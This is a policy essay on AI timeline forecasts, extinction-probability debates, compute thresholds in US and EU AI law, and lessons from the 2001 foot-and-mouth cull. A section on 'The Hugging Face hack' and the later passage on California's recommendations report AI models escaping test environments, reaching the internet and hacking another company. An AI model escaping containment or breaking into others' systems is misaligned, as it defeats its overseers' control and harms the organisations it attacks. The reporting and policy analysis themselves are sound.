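| November 2026 | An AI system that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

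In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In April, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August it put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's predictions about coding automation had been good, but its prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 was wrong.

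The biggest change followed a METR report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that scores on a combined index of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, and stressed how uncertain this was. The public version omitted the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

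Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined the two figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Of the extra 0.9, 80% is 0.72, so AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That was five months ahead of the acceleration in *AI 2027*. Everyone in the group now expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

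The original forecast's dates therefore look much more accurate than they did a year ago, and critics can no longer count on them to fail. But this does little to support the original simulation, which had real errors, and correcting them produced a date that now looks too late. The new forecast also depends heavily on METR's guess of 80%, and most of the tests in METR's index have answers that a computer can check. Deciding which research to pursue is much harder to test, and METR's November results suggest that AI models are still weaker at it.

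Agreement among forecasting methods offers limited reassurance. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on task length, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue all gave similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming its existing views.

### The argument against using the probabilities

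The strongest case against basing policy on AI extinction probabilities is an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton University. They start from the principle that a government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom to those who disagree. If it acts on a probability, it therefore has to explain where the number came from, and they argue that no available method provides an explanation. They do not object to forecasting as research.

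The most common way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, but neither shows whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people could control it.

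A tested theory can sometimes support a risk estimate when there are no past cases. No asteroid has caused human extinction, but astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory links present AI systems to human extinction. Even estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI start from rough guesses about the brain, and they do not cover loss of control.

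Governments might still trust the personal judgment of people with good forecasting records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions is no evidence of skill at predicting rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. This forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Telling the two apart with confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule. The logarithmic rule also imposes an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure between 0.01% and 1% is safer giving the higher figure.

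They also think that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI forecasting, which would push average risk estimates upward. They accept that some factors might lead forecasters to underestimate the risk, but put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They conclude that governments should reject limits on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They exempt forecasts of AI milestones from their criticism, because these can be checked.

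Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that all policymakers rely on expectations about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asked by how much. Words such as "negligible" hide the same guesses and mean different things to different readers. Hickman also pointed to questions where the reference class is poor but forecasts have been useful. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February, when some commentators were still ruling it out.

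The Ukraine example is of limited help because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of that kind. Troops were visible on the border, the answer came within weeks, and countries have often invaded their neighbors. Hickman's reply makes a much stronger point that decisions still rest on a guess even when people reject numerical estimates. A reader commenting on the essay similarly objected that if the risk is really unknown, policies should also hold up if it turns out to be high, and that a rule that considers only the case of negligible risk is itself a bet.

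Another reader raised a problem for both sides. An extinction probability is hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies what people will do about the danger. The chance that an asteroid destroys civilization is lower if governments would deflect it, and it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection program because the chance is low. AI companies work on control as part of making products that do what customers want, so it isn't clear what "doing nothing" would mean for AI. The AI Futures Project had the same problem. It admitted in August 2026 that some of its forecasters had been assuming no government intervention while its documents implied the opposite. It now estimates what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates describe scenarios.

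### Officials who cited the estimates

Senior officials have heard these numbers. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about technology because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. That is three times Carlsmith's original figure and about 40 times the superforecasters' median for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor took her remark as evidence that few people can interpret such numbers. They would call someone a techno-optimist only if the person's estimate were about a thousand times lower. Khan announced no policy based on her estimate.

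Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the paper, for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Later that month Douthat interviewed Vance, who mentioned having read it. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* notes that Douthat set existential risk aside when he asked about AI's downsides. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if necessary, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

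Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference in May 2025 that the Commission expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people had expected this to happen around 2050. Campaigners asked for the evidence, and the Commission referred, among other things, to public remarks by the heads of AI companies. None of the four methods described above had produced the 2026 date.

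Two reports written for governments used estimates more directly. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI delivered a report that the US State Department had commissioned. Its researchers had informally asked staff at leading AI companies for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" that year, and the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The report warned that these figures were probably biased. It recommended strict legal limits on AI training, but the State Department did not endorse the report. The *International AI Safety Report*, which about 30 governments support, cited METR's time horizons in an October 2025 update as evidence of how fast AI was improving, but did not use them to estimate a date for AGI or a probability of catastrophe.

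These are all citations, and it is hard to find a decision that would have been different without the number. The most direct recorded effect is on other forecasts. METR's report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to change its published dates within a week. A minister who reads both may think that two organizations reached the same conclusion independently, when the forecast takes its main input from METR. The two groups also overlap, since Jurkovic contributed to METR's November update.

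### Presentation, prestige, timing or merit

*AI 2027* is the best example for the presentation account. In titotal's view, it spread because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks, and very few of them can have checked the code. But most people remember it for the story, which would have been almost as vivid without the simulation. Precise figures do not seem to have been necessary for political attention either. In her 2023 State of the Union address, von der Leyen quoted a sentence from a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety. The sentence ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and contains no numbers.

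Prestige is a better-supported explanation. The European Commission relied on executives at AI companies, and Gladstone AI asked employees. Journalists wanted to interview Kokotajlo partly because of his years at OpenAI. Relying on insiders makes some sense because they see AI systems before anyone else does. But their employers gain from the belief that AI will soon be very powerful, and outsiders usually cannot see the evidence. METR saw such evidence at Anthropic but could not publish all of it.

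The merit account fits METR's trend, which rests on measurements, has held up under reanalysis and is open to correction. It partly fits the *AI 2027* dates, because the group published its methods, admitted errors and has so far been roughly right about the pace. It does not fit probabilities of extinction, because Khan's 15%, Carlsmith's 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38% cannot all be good estimates, and nobody can tell which is best.

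The estimates have had so little visible effect mainly because of timing. Vance had no deadline when he read *AI 2027*, and no fixed limit like Britain's intensive-care capacity to compare it with. His answer to Douthat also suggests that a better probability would not have changed much. Under the decision rule p > A / L, even 0.38% can justify expensive precautions when the possible loss is human extinction. Vance did not dispute the probability but doubted that an American pause would work if China carried on. None of these estimates addresses the cost or effect of acting.

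## Compute thresholds in AI law

Officials have mostly quoted probabilities of AI catastrophe without acting on them, but legislators have written thresholds for training compute into several statutes. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any AI model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, but the same threshold is now law in California, New York and Illinois and appears in a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

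### How governments chose the two lines

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of AI models above a compute threshold to report how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and what they had learned from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. The order gave no reason for either figure. It told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and used these numbers in the meantime.

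No AI model on the market had crossed 10^26 at that point, as Michelle Lopes Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a critical August 2026 essay for the Center for Data Innovation. The drafters therefore seem to have wanted a threshold just above existing models. *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 Associated Press story published by KSL, reports that people who had drafted such rules wanted to separate the best models of the day from a more powerful next generation, and that they admitted the number was an imperfect start.

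Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's bills, gave a more specific defense of the 10^26 threshold. He wrote that it excluded many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm, since the models already on the market had been tested for highly hazardous abilities. This is a good reason to set the threshold above those models, but it is not evidence that danger begins at 10^26 rather than at 3 × 10^26 or 10^27.

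The European Commission explained its lower threshold in a Q&A in December 2023. It said that 10^25 captured the most advanced AI models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. Wiener left out much the same models because tests had found no critical danger, whereas the Commission included them because the tests could not rule it out. The tenfold gap between the thresholds reflects a disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof, which no measurement could have settled.

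The EU threshold is also less rigid. The law presumes that an AI model above it poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. But the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

### From a revoked order to state law

Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, about three months after Biden's order. It would have applied to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations opposed it, according to a California Assembly analysis. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in part that it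 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

The two bills differ in how easily the state can move the line. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the Government Operations Agency could have replaced the original figures with its own. SB 53 started out with a similar provision. In July 2025, according to another California Assembly analysis, the bill let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer to keep up with the technology. By September, legislators had narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. A further California Assembly analysis lists four of the changes:

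- They dropped independent audits, which were to begin in 2030.
- They raised the revenue line for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- They excluded AI models below the compute threshold.
- They removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition.

The 10^26 threshold thus became more important and harder to change at the same time. Starting in 2027, the Department of Technology will advise on redefining the law's scope, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, but only legislators can act on the advice. The state's own experts had recommended more flexibility. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on which Wiener said he had based the amended bill, called thresholds imperfect but necessary and advised lawmakers to provide ways of updating both the number and what it measures.

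Other lawmakers then copied California.

| Rule | Line in FLOP | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Revoked |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Developer can rebut the presumption | Enacted |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Strictest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Enacted |
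| New York RAISE Act (amended 2026) | 10^26 | As in California | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | As in California | House draft |

New York's law originally had a cost floor of $100 million and covered distilled AI models, which are small models trained on the output of larger ones. In March 2026 the state removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, also lists the 10^26 threshold, alongside tests such as a company valuation above $10 billion.

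*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American and international rules had converged on how to govern AI developers but still differed on the size of the models they covered.

### The steps from computation to danger

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo and colleagues, sets out the three steps of the policy model behind a compute threshold and shows that some are better supported than others.

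The first step, from computation to accuracy, is the best supported. During training, an AI model predicts pieces of data, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Researchers have found that loss falls fairly smoothly as developers increase computation, data and the model's adjustable numbers (parameters) in the right proportions, following mathematical relationships called scaling laws.

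The second step goes from accuracy to capability, or what the AI model can do in practice. More accurate AI models are generally more capable, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, then scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artifact of tests that give no credit for a nearly right answer. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or doesn't.

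The third step goes from capability to risk. An AI model that is good at writing software is probably also good at breaking into it. Heim and Koessler add that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so failures do more damage. But the harm also depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards the developer adds and how well potential victims can defend themselves, none of which a FLOP count measures.

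Errors accumulate along such a chain. As an invented example, suppose that computation has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, capability has a correlation of 0.6 with risk, and computation affects risk only through capability. In the simplest (linear) case, the correlation between computation and risk is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so computation would account for 0.48^2, or about 23%, of the variation in risk. That would be useful for deciding which AI models to examine first, but not for deciding which ones are safe.

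Improvements made after the main training run weaken the chain further. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar techniques can improve an AI model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the computation would, although fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the computation used. An AI model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore stay under the American threshold after fine-tuning, yet could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The EU counts this later computation. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because developers and their customers fine-tune the same AI model many times.

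### What it costs to reach the line

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of training a model at each threshold. Clark assumed that a developer rented Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and that training used 40% of each chip's maximum speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second.

operations per chip per hour = 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18

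chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP = 10^26 / (2.88 × 10^18) = 34.7 million

At $2 an hour, this comes to $69.4 million. Clark added 50% for failed runs and faults, which brings the estimate to $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25. A developer with 10,000 chips would need about 145 days to reach 10^26. The estimate leaves out staff, data and experiments before the main run.

By Clark's figure, 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million in 2024, so SB 1047's compute and cost tests were almost equivalent that year. As chips got cheaper, the cost test would have exempted more and more AI models above the compute threshold. New York's original cost floor would have done the same, but the state removed it, so falling prices will not exempt models above its compute threshold.

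Clark's speed applies to 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs only about half as many operations a second in the more precise 16-bit format, so two developers who run the same chips for the same time can report totals that differ by a factor of two, depending on the format. There is also no standard method of counting operations. Heim and Koessler think such details are unimportant because the computation used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, so a factor of two equals about six months of growth. That is right for the general trend, but a factor of two can determine whether a developer close to the threshold crosses it.

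The Associated Press described 10^26 as the number of calculations "each second", but it is the total for the whole of training. A computer that fast would need about 125 billion of Clark's chips.

### How fixed lines drift

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If a capability takes C operations today and algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the same capability takes C / g^t operations after t years. With g = 3, an AI model that required 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would require 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in 2026.

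Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates, for both image classifiers and language models, that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computation every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the computation needed to match an older model falls 16-fold in three years, from 10^26 operations to about 6.3 × 10^24. The estimates predate the AI models of 2026, and the pace may have changed since. At either rate, a developer could now match a 10^26-operation AI model from 2023 while staying below even the EU's threshold. At Clark's prices, the cost would have fallen from $104 million to between $4 million and $7 million.

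Meanwhile the largest training runs have grown. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and fourfold growth each year for three years would bring its successors to about 1.3 × 10^27. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives a similar rough figure of 10^27 for leading AI models.

A compute threshold that was above every AI model in 2023 is now far below the largest ones, while better algorithms let models stay under it with abilities that would once have required crossing it. Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. To watch models whose abilities are new and poorly understood, they should raise it as the largest training runs grow. If the aim is to catch any model with a specific dangerous ability, they should lower it as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler concede that the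 right direction is not obvious. They mention other reasons to raise the threshold, such as evidence that the models it covers are harmless, and note that the right level also depends on how well society can withstand attacks.

### The defense: a cheap first filter

Pistillo and colleagues agree with Heim and Koessler that compute is a crude proxy for risk but the best available first filter. Developers have to plan their compute before training begins, so regulators can get the figure early, and companies that rent out chips can confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts universities and small companies.

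Capability tests and user counts measure risk better than compute does, but regulators can test a model only once it is at least partly trained, and can count its users only after release. The EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order on AI mostly used compute as an early filter, to trigger notification and testing.

The decision rule from epidemics, under which acting is worthwhile if p × L > A, supports a crude filter when the scrutiny is cheap. California's law treats damage of a billion dollars as one form of catastrophe. Suppose a safety review costs $1 million and would prevent such damage in one case out of ten. The review is worthwhile if the chance of the damage is above 1%, because 0.01 × 0.1 × $1 billion = $1 million. Nobody can say whether a given AI model is above or below 1%, and many might be well below it. This defense of a crude filter also depends on the duties staying light.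 If crossing the threshold led to a ban that cost $1 billion, the ban would not be worthwhile even if it always prevented the damage.

Heim and Koessler also argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade, since a developer who uses less compute normally gets a weaker AI model. This argument is less convincing, because the Center for Data Innovation lists several ways to make a small AI model that keeps much of a large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. They include distillation and pruning, which removes the less useful parts of a model. New York had covered distilled AI models but dropped them for the sake of uniform wording, so legislators knew they were reopening this gap.

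### The critics and the forecasts

Computer scientist Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, wrote the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in July 2024. She argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for compute as a proxy for risk and that existing thresholds were "likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that she had misunderstood what the thresholds do in existing law. The two sides agree on most of the facts. Hooker's criticism is strong against treating 10^26 operations as the point where danger begins, but weaker against using it only to decide which models to examine further.

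Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, raised a different objection in the same news story. He said a widely used model can do more harm than a large experimental one, yet only the large one exceeds the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users as a second test, which would address his objection, but only after a model is released.

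Newer AI models called reasoning models do much of their work while answering a question, when they produce long chains of intermediate steps. The Center for Data Innovation points out that training compute does not include this work. Two AI models with identical abilities can therefore face different rules.

Forecasts of how many AI models will cross the thresholds are relevant to the opposite worry, that the rules will cover too much. According to the Center, xAI's Grok 3 became the first AI model above 10^26 in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI expects roughly 30 notable ones by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives 90% ranges of 45 to 148 models above 10^26 and 103 to 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are consistent, since steady growth between Epoch AI's figures gives about 56 models in 2028,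 which is within the paper's range for 10^26. Both extrapolate from past growth in training runs.

The Center concludes that a threshold meant for a handful of AI models will soon cover a couple of hundred, in effect taxing harmless products. This overstates the burden of the American laws, because one large company may train dozens of models, and in California only developers with $500 million in revenue have the strictest duties. A smaller developer that crosses the threshold has to publish only a higher-level summary. The criticism applies better to the EU, which has no revenue test and a threshold that takes a tenth as much compute to cross. Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

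Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every AI model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 models a year, few enough for a small agency to examine. But a model that can help someone build a weapon could drop out of the rules when a competitor trains a bigger one, even though it is no less dangerous than before. The Center would instead have a federal agency define the frontier by dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. That is closer to the real concern, but developers and regulators would no longer know before training which models the rules cover.

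### The Hugging Face hack

In late July 2026, two AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Supporters of AI safety laws had warned about this kind of event, but California's rules did not require OpenAI to disclose it, and the company did so voluntarily.

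*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. That threshold does not depend on computation. The incidents that developers must report mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage. A break-in that exposes another company's data does not meet that threshold.

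In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it by covering AI models during training and evaluation, and by requiring developers to watch for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Neither change would alter the law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

The episode is therefore better evidence that California wasted the main advantage of a compute filter than that such filters don't work. The law could identify an AI model as important before its training had finished, but the duty to report did not begin until serious harm had occurred. The exception is a rule in the California Legislature's *CA SB53* that requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using an AI model internally. These summaries cover harm that the company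 thinks might happen.

Wiener blames the narrowing of the earlier bill and thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. But that bill had the same compute threshold, so his complaint, too, is about the duties of developers above that threshold.

### Should the line be 10^25?

A proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations reopened the argument in November 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for national AI safety legislation. On 30 November David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that the threshold was about a hundred times below the computation used for leading models. Developers of much weaker systems would have to follow rules meant for the strongest ones, and well-funded laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than their smaller rivals.

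The objection about fixed costs is sound, since a $1 million compliance program adds 10% to the cost of a $10 million training run but 1% to the cost of a $100 million run. Legislators could address most of it by combining the lower threshold with a revenue test like California's.

Sacks's comparison with 10^27 is more doubtful. In December, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the company's AI models from 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's AI models are among the strongest available, so if he is right, the threshold in the three state laws misses many of the AI models that legislators had in mind. He said most, not all, so the largest runs may still have reached 10^27.

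The remark also casts doubt on the implicit policy model. The forecasts of 200 AI models above the threshold assume that developers will keep using more computation for each generation, so the forecasts would be too high if a company could get leading results with less. Heim and Koessler anticipated a similar problem in 2024, writing that regulators should rely more on other measures if the scaling laws stopped holding.

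McCandlish's statement is Anthropic's own account of figures it does not normally publish, and the answer could depend on how the company counted. California includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in the total, and reinforcement learning has become a much bigger part of developers' work. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since a 10^25 threshold would cover more of its own models but also those of many competitors. Pistillo and colleagues say that outsiders can verify training compute afterward, and a regulator would have good reason to do so in this case.

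California may be moving away from size as the main test. On 18 November the state published recommendations for its next AI law, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

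The main reason the state gave was dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments. If legislators apply the baseline to every company, even those below the 10^26-operation threshold will have some duties. Legislators will probably still need a cutoff for expensive duties such as independent testing at every stage, which would be absurd to require of a two-person start-up.

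### Why 10^26 spread

Polished presentation explains little of the compute threshold's influence. The threshold comes with no chart, computer code or decimal places, and a round power of ten is visibly a rough guess. It is easy to write into a statute, but that is useful in a law, not a sign of polish. Opponents also found it easy to attack. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, for example, asked on a podcast what would happen if curing cancer took an AI model of that size.

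Prestige and access had more effect. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the amended SB 53 as the work of a group led by "some of the world's leading AI experts". The circle of advisers is small. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the later jobs of its contributors. One now works at the California office that receives incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led the governor's expert group, has joined Anthropic. One of the report's advisers is at OpenAI. Such people can spread an idea quickly among governments and companies. But the governor's experts had advised lawmakers to keep thresholds adjustable, and the legislature adopted the number and dropped the Attorney General's power to adjust it.

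Governments have a good reason to use compute, since nobody has found another measure that regulators can know before training ends. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who campaigned for SB 1047, called it "sort of the best thing we have". But technical merit cannot explain the choice of 10^26 as the threshold, because the EU looked at the same technology in the same year and chose 10^25.

Timing is the best explanation for the number itself. In October 2023 the White House needed a threshold immediately, so it chose a provisional one that no existing AI model would cross. Wiener needed one a few months later, and the federal figure was available. After that, each legislature had a reason to copy the last one, and the reason was unrelated to evidence about AI. Developers want to follow one definition across the country, and a state that chooses another has to defend its choice. New York replaced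 its own tests with California's within months.

Manski listed coordination among the arguments for a single official number, and found that such arguments hold only in limited contexts. A legal threshold may be one such context, since companies benefit from a shared threshold even if it is slightly wrong. But the threshold also becomes hard to correct. The Commerce Department could have changed the federal figure by itself, whereas changing the 10^26 threshold now requires persuading three state legislatures.

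## What critics say is wrong with model governance

Compute thresholds are hard to correct once legislators have adopted them. Vets, epidemiologists and members of Parliament have raised similar problems with older policy models. Their target is often model governance, meaning the rules and roles that decide who builds, checks, approves, updates and retires a policy model. Five complaints recur:

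- The people who build a policy model also advise on how to use it.
- The code and assumptions become public only after the decision.
- One discipline dominates the advice.
- Officials ignore costs that the policy model leaves out.
- Nobody has the job of updating or retiring it.

British vets made several of these complaints after the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, during which Ferguson and other modelers who later worked on Covid-19 advised the government.

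### The foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001

Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, and a country that has it loses much of its livestock trade. Thrusfield's *Veterinary epidemiology in disease-control policy-making* reports that the British epidemic began on a pig farm, where the animals had probably eaten badly treated, illegally imported meat. Sheep markets then spread the virus. Officials first suspected the disease at an Essex abattoir on 19 February and confirmed it the next day. By then at least 57 farms had it. Officials banned livestock movements on 23 February. *Parallels, differences and lessons* (Sumption, Knight-Jones and colleagues, 2020) cites an official inquiry's estimate that a ban on 20 February would have made the epidemic a third to a half smaller.

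The agriculture ministry was still recovering from criticism of how it had handled mad cow disease. In *Modeling disease spread*, Kahn (2009) blames the arrival of an ad hoc group of modelers on the ministry's lack of preparation and its delay in starting slaughter. David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, assembled the group.

Keeling and colleagues, one of the modeling teams, treated each farm as a single unit. In simplified form, they calculated

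rate at which farm i infects farm j = infectiousness of i × susceptibility of j × K(d)

A farm's infectiousness and susceptibility rose with its number of animals, and K(d) fell with the distance d between the two farms, so the neighbors of an infected farm were the most likely to be incubating the virus. Slaughtering their livestock would remove hidden infections and leave fewer farms for the virus to infect. Imperial's team concluded that faster slaughter of infected herds would slow the epidemic, but that rapid control also required culling or vaccination around each outbreak. They concluded that culling would work better than vaccination.

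From 22 March, the government culled sheep within 3 km of infected farms in north Cumbria and southwest Scotland. From 27 March, it also aimed to slaughter the livestock on every infected farm within 24 hours and on every neighboring farm within 48, a policy known as the contiguous cull.

By the end of September, 2,026 farms had confirmed infections. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, count another 8,570 farms that lost livestock as a precaution, more than four for each confirmed case. About 4.2 million animals died in the culls, and another 2.3 million because the movement ban left them without grazing. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* cites an estimate of £6.5 billion in lost income, including tourism.

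### The vets' case and the modelers' defense

In *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (2006), Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor blamed the extra culling on "unvalidated predictive models" and accused the modelers of "scientific opportunism". They estimated that about ten million animals died, presumably counting lambs and calves that the official count omitted.

*Destructive tension* (Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, 2011) argued that the movement ban and the traditional slaughter of infected herds had controlled the spread seven days before the contiguous cull began. Blood tests on sheep from the 3 km cull found infection in only one flock. The paper called the models "severely flawed" because the modelers had used data from dissimilar epidemics, inaccurate livestock counts and improbable assumptions about how much virus infected herds gave off.

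*Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013), a study of how these models gained authority, cites reconstructions that support the vets on timing. New infections peaked between 19 and 21 March, and reported cases peaked on 26 March. One modeler interviewed for the study described a farm database whose coordinates could put a farm in the middle of the North Sea. Keeling and colleagues listed seven kinds of uncertainty, but only in the online supplement to their paper.

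King defended the cull to a parliamentary inquiry by pointing out how closely the epidemic had followed the forecast curve, saying "the prediction was not too bad". But Imperial's published version of the curve used data up to 29 March, three days after reported cases had peaked. It is easier to forecast a decline that has already begun than to forecast the turning point, although nobody could have been sure at the time that the peak had passed.

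Tildesley and colleagues offered a better defense by simulating the epidemic with different versions of the contiguous cull and counting the farms that lost livestock.

| Neighboring farms culled | Average number of farms losing livestock | 95% range | Average length in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,145 | 9,499–16,188 | 346 |
| Some, chosen for lowest risk | 11,405 | 9,105–13,186 | 234 |
| Some, chosen at random | 10,413 | 8,504–11,796 | 208 |
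| All | 9,223 | 7,525–11,040 | 195 |
| What happened in 2001 | 10,598 | | 220 |

Keeling and three colleagues judged that the real policy fell between the random and lowest-risk versions, so it would have saved roughly 1,700 to 2,700 farms. But they had estimated the simulation's inputs from the same epidemic, and Keeling was helping to evaluate a model derived from his own. The actual total of 10,598 farms is also within the range for no contiguous cull, so the total alone is not enough to show that the policy worked.

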